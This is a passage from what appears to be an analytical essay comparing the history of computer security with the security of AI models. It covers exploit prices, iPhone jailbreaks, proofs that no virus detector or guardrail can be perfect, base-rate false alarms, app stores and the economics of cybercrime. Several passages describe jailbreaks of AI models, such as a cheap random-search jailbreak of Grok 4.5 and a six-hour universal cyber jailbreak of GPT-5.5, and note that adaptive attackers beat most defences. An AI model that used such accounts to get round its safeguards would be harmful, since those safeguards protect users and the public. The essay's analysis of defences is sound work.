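| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | Remote takeover of an iPhone |
| August 2016 | Apple | $200,000 | Flaws in the iPhone's secure start-up code |
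| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | Remote takeover of an iPhone |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | Remote takeover without any action by the user |
| August 2019 | Apple | $1 million | Remote takeover without any action by the user |
| April 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million | Remote takeover without any action by the user |
| October 2025 | Apple | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses | An attack as capable as commercial spyware |

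These prices are offers, and nobody outside the trade knows how often buyers pay the maximum. When Apple raised its maximum reward in 2025, it said it had paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since 2020, an average of about $44,000 each. Prices also depend on demand, so part of the rise may only reflect more governments buying.

Exploit prices can also fall. In May 2020 Zerodium announced that it would stop buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for some months because it had received too many. This oversupply was a bad sign for Apple's security at the time, and it would not have happened if attack costs had risen steadily. The trend over the whole decade is still clearly upward, since Apple's maximum bounty rose tenfold and the attacks required to earn it became much more demanding.

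### The iPhone jailbreaks

The AI term "jailbreak" comes from the iPhone, which runs only software that Apple has approved. Within weeks of the phone's launch in 2007, owners were using exploits to remove this restriction from their own phones, which they called jailbreaking. Later that year, the website JailbreakMe did this through a flaw in the phone's browser, and new versions followed in 2010 and 2011. An owner only had to visit the page, so a criminal could have used the same flaw for a drive-by download.

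For several years, public jailbreaks kept pace with new versions of iOS. One called evasi0n, released in February 2013, jailbroke nearly seven million devices in four days. After iOS 8 came out in 2014 and iOS 9 in 2015, users waited only about a month for a jailbreak. In May 2020 a group called unc0ver released one that used a zero-day and worked on the latest iPhones, and Apple fixed the flaw in little more than a week.

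Then the gaps grew longer. Owners of recent iPhones waited more than a year for a jailbreak of iOS 15, released in September 2021, and by then Apple had fixed the flaws in newer versions. Two years after iOS 17 came out in September 2023, there was still no public jailbreak of it for any iPhone. But in 2019 a researcher had published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of every iPhone from 2011 to 2017. Apple couldn't change that code after manufacture, so those phones will always have the flaw, although using it requires a cable and physical access.

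Apple's hardening explains much of this. From 2018 its processors attached a cryptographic signature to important pointers, so an attacker who overwrote one also had to forge its signature. Apple added memory tagging in 2025. Fewer people also wanted to jailbreak their phones, since Apple had added many of the features they used to jailbreak for. People able to write a jailbreak had more to gain from selling the flaws they found, because a flaw worth a million dollars to a broker loses most of its value once its finder gives it away.

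Free jailbreaks that anyone could download disappeared, but some attackers could still break into iPhones. In 2016 researchers caught Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, using three zero-days against the phone of a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. Charrier and colleagues attributed more of the zero-days of 2025 to companies that sell surveillance tools than to state espionage groups, for the first time since Google began counting.

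### Why exploit prices and jailbreak costs don't match

Browsers and phones have become much more expensive to attack since 2008, but somebody can still break into all of them, so by the worst-case standard they have made no progress. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that jailbreaking most AI models is still cheap, and they think this explains why real attackers seldom use expensive methods.

The price of an exploit is only one part of the cost of an attack. If an exploit costs *F*, reaches *n* victims before the vendor fixes the flaw, and costs *m* for each additional victim, the average cost per victim is

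*F*/*n* + *m*

Blackhole's customers paid a small fixed cost (*F*) and spread it over many victims (*n*). The sandbox raised *F* because attackers had to find more flaws, and silent updates reduced *n* because victims stopped being vulnerable sooner. In 2024, Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit. Spread over 10,000 victims, that would be $300 each, more than most criminals could make from an ordinary computer, and attacking that many people would probably expose the exploit. A government that wants to read one dissident's messages may be willing to pay the full price. The higher cost therefore drove out mass infection but not targeted spying.

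An attacker will also look for the cheapest way to reach the same goal. If a browser exploit costs millions and a convincing email costs almost nothing, making the exploit more expensive doesn't protect someone who would fall for the email. The cost of an exploit is therefore a good measure of a browser's security, but it can badly overstate how safe the user is.

FAR.AI's figure of $58 for a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 covers only the computing for a random search with a ready-made toolkit, and it doesn't depend on a sale. A broker's price for a phone exploit pays for months of expert work, the buyer's exclusive use of the exploit and the seller's profit. The exploit also gives the buyer control of someone else's phone, whereas a jailbreak gets answers from a model that the attacker can usually access already.

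The $58 is more comparable to the rent for Blackhole, which also packaged known techniques for people who could not have found them. The nearest equivalent to the broker's prices may be the rewards that AI companies offer. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of their safeguards against biological weapons, while Apple's maximum reward was $2 million. But these rewards reflect what each company is willing to pay as much as how hard the work is.

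Expert time is easier to compare. VUPEN, a company that sold exploits, said it needed about six weeks to break Chrome in 2012, while AISI's testers needed six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5. The gap is large, but VUPEN was boasting, and AISI's testers only had to get the model to comply with a fixed list of requests that OpenAI supplied.

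## What did malware defence settle for?

An attacker who can't afford a browser exploit can still persuade someone to install a harmful program. Malware, meaning software that harms the person who runs it, often doesn't rely on a flaw in the computer. The defender has to decide whether an unfamiliar program is harmful, much as an AI classifier has to judge an unfamiliar prompt. Sandboxes and memory-safe languages don't depend on that judgement. Antivirus companies have had to make it since the late 1980s, and the proof that nobody can always get it right dates from about the same time.

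### Cohen's theorem

Fred Cohen wrote what he describes as the first virus in November 1983, for a university seminar on computer security. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. In five trials on a Unix machine, his virus gave him full control every time in under an hour. He then proved that no detector can recognise every virus without error. The proof starts from a perfect detector and reaches a contradiction:

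1. Suppose that a detector *D* can examine any program, always gives an answer and is always right.
2. Someone writes a program *P* that contains *D* and runs it on *P*'s own code.
3. If *D* answers that *P* is a virus, *P* stops without infecting anything.
4. If *D* answers that *P* is not a virus, *P* infects another program.

*D* is wrong in both cases, so no such detector can exist.

Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, gets Cohen's result from ordinary programs instead of one that looks contrived. He adds an instruction to infect a file to the end of any program, after redirecting the program's own changes to temporary copies of files so that it can't infect anything earlier. The combined program acts as a virus only if the original part eventually finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore tell whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in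 the 1930s that no program can do that. Chess and White, in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000), added that there are single viruses that no detector can identify without error.

Any real detector must therefore miss some viruses, flag some clean programs or sometimes fail to give an answer. Cohen observed that any given virus can be detected, but that someone can write a virus to get past any given detector. He suggested accepting both false alarms and misses in order to catch many viruses, and the industry settled for roughly that.

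### Vassilev's proof about AI guardrails

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof that every finite set of guardrails has some prompt that defeats it. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist there, had posted the proof as a preprint in December 2025 and published the journal version in May 2026 (Vassilev, 2026).

In the preprint *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) considers an organisation whose policy divides prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones. He represents all its guardrails, from filters on training data to monitoring, as a "checker", a procedure that accepts a statement only if there is a proof it can verify. He first assumes that prompts can be any length and computing power is unlimited. There are then infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence.

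The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every truth. For any number *n*, the statement "no program of *n* bits or fewer outputs the prompt *x*" is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because only finitely many programs are that short.

Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could then go through every unacceptable prompt and every possible proof until it found a verified case, and output that prompt. The program would contain only some fixed instructions and *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to store. For a large *n*, it would be far shorter than *n* bits, yet it would output a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for any prompt, although the statement is often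 true.

The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the shortest program that produces the prompt. A guardrail doesn't need to know this length to decide whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but the proof doesn't establish this, and it even assumes that its search program can list every prompt the policy forbids. Also, no prompt can get past a guardrail that refuses everything, so a theorem of this kind needs a condition about the harmless requests that a guardrail must let through. Cohen's theorem has one, because his detector must also be right about clean programs.

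Vassilev's version for real systems limits prompts to a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The number of prompts is then finite, and a long enough list could in principle label every one. His practical point still holds, because a window can hold so much text that no organisation could test every prompt that fits. Evans similarly notes that real computers have finite memory, so a perfect answer about viruses exists in principle, but finding it could take an astronomical number of steps.

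Vassilev's conclusion is probably true of any guardrail that lets a chatbot remain useful. The best evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attackers beat most of the 12 defences they tried. Cohen's theorem also applies directly to part of what AI safeguards do, because a cyber safeguard often has to judge how a user's program would behave.

### What the theorems leave open

Cohen's proof doesn't establish whether a detector misses one virus in ten or one in a billion, or how long an attacker would take to find one it misses. Vassilev points out that his own proof doesn't show attackers how to find an attack. He told NIST that the goal is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can spend, and he recommends constantly searching for weaknesses, updating regularly and recovering quickly. In effect, his standard is the cost of an attack, which his theorem doesn't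 address.

The worst case and the ordinary case can differ greatly. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studied a gatekeeper that decides whether programs written by an AI system may run. He generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which 1.6 per cent would eventually perform a forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, a test that ran each one for 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones. At 32 steps it missed 0.2 per cent, and at 128 steps it missed none.

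He then wrote a program for each of eight gatekeepers. Like Cohen's, each program was designed to ask for the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and do the opposite. Seven gatekeepers got it wrong at every setting he tried. The eighth was always right because it ran the program for the whole period that the rule covered, which is the slowest possible test. Random programs are not a sample of malware, and Pérez-Acle makes no claim about how often deployed systems fail. But malware authors can buy the products their victims use and test against them, so their programs have more in common with the ones he wrote to defeat a particular gatekeeper than with random programs.

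### From signatures to endpoint monitoring

Early antivirus programs searched files for signatures, strings of bytes typical of a known virus. Cohen had already shown that a virus could be changed to evade such a search. His example virus marked infected files with the line 1234567, which a scanner could look for, but an attacker who knew this could change the mark to 123456. By the early 1990s, up to 100 new viruses were appearing each month.

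Fixed signatures were nearly useless against polymorphic viruses, which encrypt themselves differently each time they spread and also vary the short routine that decrypts them. Two copies may have hardly any bytes in common. Antivirus makers responded by running a suspect file inside a simulated computer until the virus had decrypted itself, and then scanning it. The simulation takes time, so the scanner has to end it at some point, and a virus can delay decrypting itself until after that.

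Other products watched for suspicious behaviour, such as one program altering another. Cohen had expected trouble here too, because useful programs can behave the same way. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus, and one of his examples was a virus that asked permission and then compressed files to save disk space. Evans gives a newer example, a program that replaces advertisements in web pages, which may be malware or an ad blocker the user wanted. Cohen also pointed out that an attacker who knows how much suspicious activity triggers an alarm can stay just below that level.

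Writing signatures became a huge job. Symantec, then one of the largest antivirus companies, created about 1.6 million in 2008, more than in all previous years combined. Companies turned to cloud reputation, in which their servers record how many customers have a file and how long it has been around. A file that nobody else has is suspicious, so malware that changes for every victim is now easier to detect. The method is hard on small developers, whose legitimate programs are also rare.

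Endpoint monitoring, which spread in the 2010s, records what programs do on each computer and sends alerts to analysts, on the assumption that some malware will get in and that someone has to find it quickly. The software needs deep access to the machine, which is itself a risk. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's product crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

Measured detection rates depend heavily on how the tester chose the malware. In 2008 Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian ran ten antivirus engines together on 7,220 samples collected over a year. The combination detected 98 per cent and covered recent threats 35 per cent better than a single engine did. Test laboratories now often report that leading products detect 99 per cent or more. In 2014 a Symantec executive told the *Wall Street Journal* that antivirus caught only 45 per cent of attacks, but he gave no method and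 his company was promoting newer products. The laboratories use samples that somebody has already identified as malicious, so their figures exclude undiscovered malware.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them malicious. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones will raise 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about 1 per cent of its alarms will be correct.

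Overlooking how rare the attacks are is called the base-rate fallacy. If *b* is the share of requests that are malicious (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The table keeps the base rate and the 99 per cent detection rate from the example and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
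|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would add only one correct alarm to each row.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that look for intruders in a network's logs. He imagined a small office that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are malicious. If a detector catches every malicious record and wrongly flags 1 harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are correct. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of its alarms are correct.

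Axelsson worried mainly about the person who has to answer the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested to him that most people lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. He cites security advice from 1948 that a burglar should get round an alarm during working hours, because staff are used to false alarms then.

A second detector helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If such a detector had the same error rates and examined the 10,100 flagged requests, it would keep 98 malicious ones and about 10 harmless ones, so 91 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. But detectors often make the same mistakes. For example, both may flag a toxicologist's question about nerve agents every time it is asked.

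The precision a defender needs depends on what follows an alarm. A single refusal only slightly inconveniences a harmless user, so an AI company can tolerate many false alarms if the response is automatic. (At the base rate in the example, at least 49 out of 50 refusals by Anthropic's latest classifiers would affect harmless requests.) Banning an account or calling the police on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

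Antivirus makers face the same choice, and a wrong automatic response can disrupt their customers' computers. In April 2010 a McAfee update mistook a Windows system file for a virus, which made many computers restart repeatedly. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma in network security, where acting on every signal is costly but ignoring them makes the detection system useless. It proposes rules for how long to wait before responding.

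### Lists of permitted programs

All these defences let a program run unless something marks it as bad. The structural change reversed this default, so that a device runs only programs that somebody has approved. Cohen had found that the only provably safe policy was isolation, in which users share nothing, but he considered it unacceptable for anyone who wants to benefit from other people's work. A list of permitted programs is a compromise, because users can still share approved programs.

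App stores rely on code signing. A developer attaches a cryptographic signature to a program, and the device checks that the signature comes from a party it trusts and that the file hasn't changed since it was signed. The store also reviews apps before approving them. Apple opened its App Store in 2008 and made it the only ordinary way to install software on an iPhone. Android phones also come with a store, but users can install apps from elsewhere.

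Signing makes polymorphism useless against these devices, because a changed copy no longer matches its signature. It also reduces the work of reviewing software, because one review covers millions of identical copies. Almost every prompt to a chatbot is new, so AI companies that want to allow only what they have approved have to approve users or purposes instead of prompts, as they do when they offer verified access.

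Pérez-Acle's theory helps explain why permission is easier than detection. A gatekeeper needs only a list that it can check and that contains every program it must run and no forbidden ones. It can reject safe programs that aren't on the list. In his exhaustive tests on tiny model programs, the simplest list for one safety rule admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe programs with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. A cleverer list would have done better on programs this small.

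### Infection rates

In its security report for 2018, Google said its own scanner had found harmful apps on 0.08 per cent of Android devices that installed apps only from its store, Google Play, and on 0.68 per cent of devices that also used other sources. People who install apps from elsewhere may also take more risks, so the store may not account for the whole difference.

Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020) used a security vendor's records from 12 million Android devices over four months of 2019 and found that between 10 and 24 per cent had encountered at least one unwanted app. Their figure is much higher partly because they also counted nuisance software such as aggressive advertising. Google Play accounted for 87 per cent of all installations and 67 per cent of unwanted ones. Alternative stores accounted for 5.7 per cent of all installations but over 10 per cent of unwanted ones, so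 an installation from an alternative store was more than twice as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play.

Microsoft made a similar change to Office documents in 2022, when it began blocking macros (small programs inside a document) by default in files from the internet. Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66 per cent between October 2021 and June 2022, as the change approached. Attackers moved to other kinds of attachment that the new default still allowed, such as disk images and shortcut files, and their use of these rose by nearly 175 per cent.

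Approvers also make mistakes. In 2015 developers in China used a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools, which added malicious code to their apps without their knowledge, and Apple approved the apps. According to emails that emerged in a later court case, 128 million people had downloaded them. Signatures can also mislead, because anyone who steals a company's signing key can sign any program in that company's name. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, used signing keys stolen from two hardware companies.

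### What permission costs

Whoever keeps the list decides what people may run. Apple has charged many developers up to 30 per cent of their sales, and for years they had no other way to reach iPhone owners. A government that wants to suppress a program also needs to pressure only a few companies. Apple removed apps that get round internet censorship from its Chinese store in 2017. In September 2021 Apple and Google both removed a voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, after pressure from the Russian government.

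Cohen anticipated part of this in 1987. He argued that a cautious policy will sometimes refuse safe things, and that a system built on such policies becomes less useful for sharing as it moves towards isolation. Laws in some places have since limited such restrictions. Since March 2024, the European Union has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones there.

Android has been moving towards requiring permission to distribute apps. In August 2025 Google announced that most Android phones would accept apps only from developers who had verified their identity, starting with four countries in September 2026. It said it had found over 50 times more malware from internet sources than on Google Play. F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for open-source apps, objected that the rule would end its project. Google later promised an exception for experienced users who accept the risk.

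## Why did insecure systems stay usable?

App stores, antivirus programs and sandboxes all let some attacks through, yet most people who relied on them came to little harm. The worst-case standard, under which an attacker needs only one way in, can't explain this, because nearly every computer has one and yet criminals don't rob everyone every day. Most users never face a determined attacker, so the strength of their defences is only part of the explanation. Herley points out in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that even two million attackers, an implausibly high number, would have had a thousand internet users each when two billion people were online.

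### Most known flaws are never used

Vendors and researchers list software vulnerabilities in a public catalogue called CVE. The Cyentia Institute, a research company, and FIRST, an association of security teams, compared 237,687 entries with records of attacks. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* reports that attackers had used 13,807 of them, about 6 per cent, and that the share was holding steady. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a study that puts the share at 5 per cent.

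Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that under 5 per cent of exploited flaws affected more than a tenth of organisations. That is fewer than 700 flaws, or about 0.3 per cent of the catalogue.

These shares are minimums, because they count only detected attacks. Even if the share stays steady, the number of exploited vulnerabilities grows as more are published. Mertens (2026), in *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS*, gives more than 29,000 new CVE entries for 2023 and more than 40,000 for 2024. At 6 per cent, that would be roughly 1,700 exploited vulnerabilities in 2023 and 2,400 in 2024.

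The other 94 per cent of flaws weren't necessarily hard to exploit. Cyentia found that 38 per cent of exploitation attempts targeted flaws published more than ten years earlier. Attackers have little reason to work on new flaws while so many organisations haven't fixed the old ones.

### Crime has to pay

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains the rest through the economics of attacks. He applies the rule that an attack must earn more than it costs, but he includes failed attempts in the average and counts the cost of finding victims and turning access into cash.

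Some attacks, such as worms and phishing emails that trick people into giving up passwords, take hardly any more work when the number of victims doubles. They reach nearly everyone, but they are conspicuous, so defenders react and rival criminals copy them. Other attacks take work for each victim, so the criminal has to choose victims well. An earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, adds that this kind of attacker needs victims whose wealth is both visible and far above average.

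Choosing victims runs into the same base-rate problem that gives defenders so many false alarms. Suppose that a share *d* of possible victims would yield a profit, and that a share *T* of attacks must succeed for the criminal to break even. The criminal picks victims by some outward sign, which correctly identifies a share *tp* of the profitable ones and wrongly picks out a share *fp* of the others. When *d* is small, the business pays only if

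*tp*/*fp* ≥ *T*/*d*

If 1 person in 10,000 is worth attacking and 1 attack in 20 must succeed, *T*/*d* is 500, so the sign a criminal uses to choose victims has to be 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else. For comparison, Herley cites figures for mammograms that give a ratio of about 14.5, after decades of medical research. A criminal without a good enough sign has to leave even the profitable victims alone.

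Attackers who break in also have to turn their access into money. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the transfer and sends the money on in a way banks can't reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers, which makes mules scarcer than passwords. Infected computers were worth little too. Criminals paid $100 to $180 per thousand in rich countries, or 10 to 18 cents each, not far above the 4 to 9 cents it would have cost to infect one with the Blackhole exploit kit. The owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned $2.7 million.

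Ransomware has since weakened this part of the argument. Attackers encrypt the victim's files and demand payment for the key, usually in cryptocurrency, so the victim sends the money and no bank can reverse the payment. Herley mentioned ransomware only as a possible strategy against people without good backups.

### What the losses add up to

Researchers led by Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, estimated the cost of cybercrime in 2012 and again in 2019. They found much the same pattern both times (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2019, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*).

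| Type of cost | Per citizen per year, in dollars or euros |
|---|---|
| Old offences that now involve computers, such as tax and welfare fraud | Low hundreds |
| Payment fraud and similar crimes that computers have transformed | Tens |
| New crimes that exist only because of computers | Tens of cents |
| Defending against the infrastructure behind the last two | Tens |

About half of all property crime had moved online, but total crime had not risen sharply. Payment fraud more than doubled in value over the seven years but fell slightly as a share of all payments. The team concluded that society should spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals. That conclusion is less certain than the estimates, because nobody knows how much crime those defences prevented.

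Industry estimates are far higher. Dark Reading's *Massive Changes to Tech and Platforms, But Cybercrime?* mentions one firm's figure of $1 trillion for 2019 and another's forecast of $6 trillion a year by 2021. The forecast would be about $770 a year per person worldwide.

Recent American figures are closer to those of Anderson's team. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that people told the FBI about $20.9 billion of losses in 2025, 26 per cent more than in 2024. That is roughly $60 per US resident. Fraud, which mostly works by deceiving people and needs no software flaw, made up 85 per cent of the losses.

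The FBI's figure for ransomware, $32.3 million, is much too low. Security Point Break (2026) cites the FBI's own warning that many victims leave lost business and repairs out of their reports. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found about $820 million in ransom payments worldwide for the same year. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, gangs claimed 50 per cent more attacks, but only 28 per cent of victims paid, a record low. The median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565 as gangs turned to larger victims.

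The fall in the share of victims who pay is uncertain. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* puts the share at 63.8 per cent for 2024, and a drop to 28 per cent in one year would be remarkable. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a security vendor's survey, found that 48 per cent of victims with encrypted data had paid, about the same as in earlier years. Some of the difference probably comes from which victims each company counted, since gangs' own claims may include attacks that did no serious harm.

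Most of the harm from ransomware also falls outside the ransom payments. Sophos puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million per incident. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion of economic damage, about three times what all the world's ransomware gangs are known to have collected that year. Herley's argument implies a limit on how much criminals earn, and therefore on how often they attack, but not on what a single attack costs the victim.

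Police and banks recover some of the losses afterwards. An FBI team that asks banks to stop fraudulent transfers froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion it pursued in 2025, or 58 per cent. The frozen money was only about 3 per cent of all reported losses, because most cases reach the team too late or never. Police in several countries arrested the leaders of major malware groups and seized their servers. Chainalysis credits such operations with splitting the large gangs into small ones, some of which write malware so badly that victims can decrypt their files for free. The number of attacks kept rising despite these operations.

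### Odlyzko's case for muddling through

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician and former cryptographer, argues in his 2019 essay "Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important" that the world has done well and that none of the long-threatened digital catastrophes has happened. Security people used to complain that accountants refused to pay for better protection. After several decades, Odlyzko writes, one has to admit that the accountants were right (passage reproduced on the law blog barnoldlaw, 2019).

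Odlyzko thinks society got by with what he calls "chewing gum and baling wire", meaning improvised repairs and methods borrowed from the physical world, such as audits, policing and backups. Experts have recommended most of these methods for decades, and organisations that neglected them did so because their losses were tolerable. He also thinks untidy software has an advantage, because intruders rarely understand it well enough to leave no trace. In his slides *How to live and prosper with insecure cyberinfrastructure*, he goes further and claims that people could not live with secure systems even if they could build them.

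Security writer Bruce Schneier accepts much of this as a description of the past. But in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay* (2019), he worries that it will stop being true once computers control cars, medical devices and power stations, because a failure can then kill people. A reader of his blog objected that if rare disasters account for most of the total loss, several quiet decades are weak evidence about the next one. Odlyzko doesn't deny that such a disaster could happen, so the dispute is mainly about how much to pay for protection against it. His evidence is strong for ordinary crime but weak for rare events that hit many organisations at once.

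### When harm spread beyond the target

Two such events happened within seven weeks of each other in 2017. In May, WannaCry, a worm that carried ransomware, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. In England it disrupted at least a third of National Health Service hospital trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. A researcher stopped the worm within hours, partly by luck, when he registered a web address that it checked before spreading. The attackers, whom the US and Britain identified as North Korean, collected only about $140,000.

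NotPetya followed in June. The Russian military released it through an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it spread using the same Windows exploit and passwords it stole along the way. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even by paying. The White House later estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk, which was not the intended target, had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, according to bartolialberto's *Attack Economics*. Its ships kept arriving in port during the ten days it had no computer systems.

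Herley's limits didn't apply to NotPetya, because attackers who want to do damage don't need the attack to make money. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, which refused to pay on the grounds that NotPetya was an act of war. Merck won in the New Jersey courts, and Lloyd's of London then told its insurers to exclude large state-backed attacks from cyber policies. Insurers can cover many small, independent losses, but a worm can make many customers claim in the same week.

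CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, has raised a similar concern about dependence on one dominant supplier. Customers trade many small, independent failures for a rare one that affects everyone at once, and few update their emergency plans to match.

Criminals who do want money have also hurt people far beyond the companies they attacked. In February 2024 ransomware shut down Change Healthcare, which processes a large part of America's medical payments. Pharmacies and clinics across the country went unpaid for weeks, and the company lost records on about 190 million people. A few months later an attack on Synnovis, which tests blood for London hospitals, forced them to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. One of the hospital trusts later said that the long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death, which no backup or refund can reverse.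 American hospitals remain exposed, and CyberScoop lists health care among the sectors that ransomware hit hardest in 2025.

### Why the people who could fix it didn't

Many of these victims had failed to install a free update. Anderson had already offered an explanation in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), arguing that insecurity persists when the party that could protect a system doesn't bear the losses if it fails.

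His main example is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

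The same reasoning applies to hijacked computers. Someone who would pay $100 for software to protect their own machine won't pay $1 to stop that machine from being used to attack Amazon. Anderson also saw good commercial reasons for selling insecure software. The first product to attract many users tends to keep them, so a company gains more by shipping early and fixing the flaws by the third version. Strict security would also have annoyed the outside developers whose programs made Windows worth buying.

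Governments have mixed motives as well. Anderson imagined an intelligence agency that finds a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, and keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese. The US National Security Agency did something very similar when it kept the flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya for its own use for years, until someone stole the exploit and published it.

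Schneier (2023) argues in *What Will It Take?* that security has never been an election issue because even spectacular failures leave 99.9 per cent of the country untouched. The low average losses that made insecurity bearable also explain why nobody was in a hurry to fix it.

### Does the balance survive AI?

AI models can now find software flaws that people missed for decades, such as one that Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD. Defenders can use this ability, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a tool for finding vulnerabilities may also help people who want to exploit them.

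Anderson's 2001 paper models a product with 1,000,000 bugs, each of which takes a tester 1,000,000,000 hours to find on average. Paddy, the attacker, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, the defender, tests for 10,000,000 hours and finds about 10,000. (Anderson wrote 100,000, but his numbers give a tenth of that.) There is only a 1 per cent chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug, so a part-time attacker can usually beat a defender who does far more testing.

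Now let AI multiply both sides' testing by *s*. The number of bugs that Paddy has found and Brian has not is

1,000,000 × (1 − e^(−*s*/1,000,000)) × e^(−*s*/100)

| Testing by both sides, compared with Anderson's case | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Bugs that Brian has missed |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 0.05 |

More testing at first helps the attacker and later helps the defender, because the bugs eventually run out. Garfinkel and Dafoe reached the same general result in 2019 with a more careful model. In real software, developers keep adding bugs, and some bugs are harder to find than others. The table also assumes that the maker repairs every bug Brian reports (over 600,000 in the third row) and that every customer installs the repairs at once. A customer who installs none faces all the bugs in the middle column.

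Many organisations are more like that customer. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. They think such firms made a fairly rational bet that attackers would leave them alone. Skilled attackers were few, partly because software companies pay people with those skills well for legal work, and police caught some of those who turned to crime.

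They argue that AI undermines the bet by doing the skilled work, which makes small, dull companies worth attacking. AI may also make criminals harder to identify, because investigators rely on human habits such as a programmer's style or reused malware. Their paper predates the models of 2026 and relies more on economic reasoning than on counts of attacks.

The evidence since then is mixed. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source maintainers early access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Schneier has described an optimistic future in which AI routinely finds and patches flaws. Patching is still slower than finding flaws, however. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched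 61 per cent, according to the October 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

The head start was also short. AISI soon found that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos at attacking computer systems, and its testers also jailbroke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. According to the 2025 update, the time available to fix a published flaw has shrunk to days in some cases. Half of the exploited flaws that Cyentia studied were first attacked within 139 days, so a firm that took a month to install an update was usually in time, but that may no longer be true.

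Break-ins may be getting cheaper. According to The Record's report on ransomware, the average price of ready-made access to a company's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Chainalysis thinks that AI is helping to mass-produce such access, though stolen passwords contribute too. Sellers have a glut of access that is hard to exploit, which suggests that people able to carry an attack through were still scarce. If AI supplies that skill as well, ransomware revenue should rise sharply, but it hadn't by the end of 2025.

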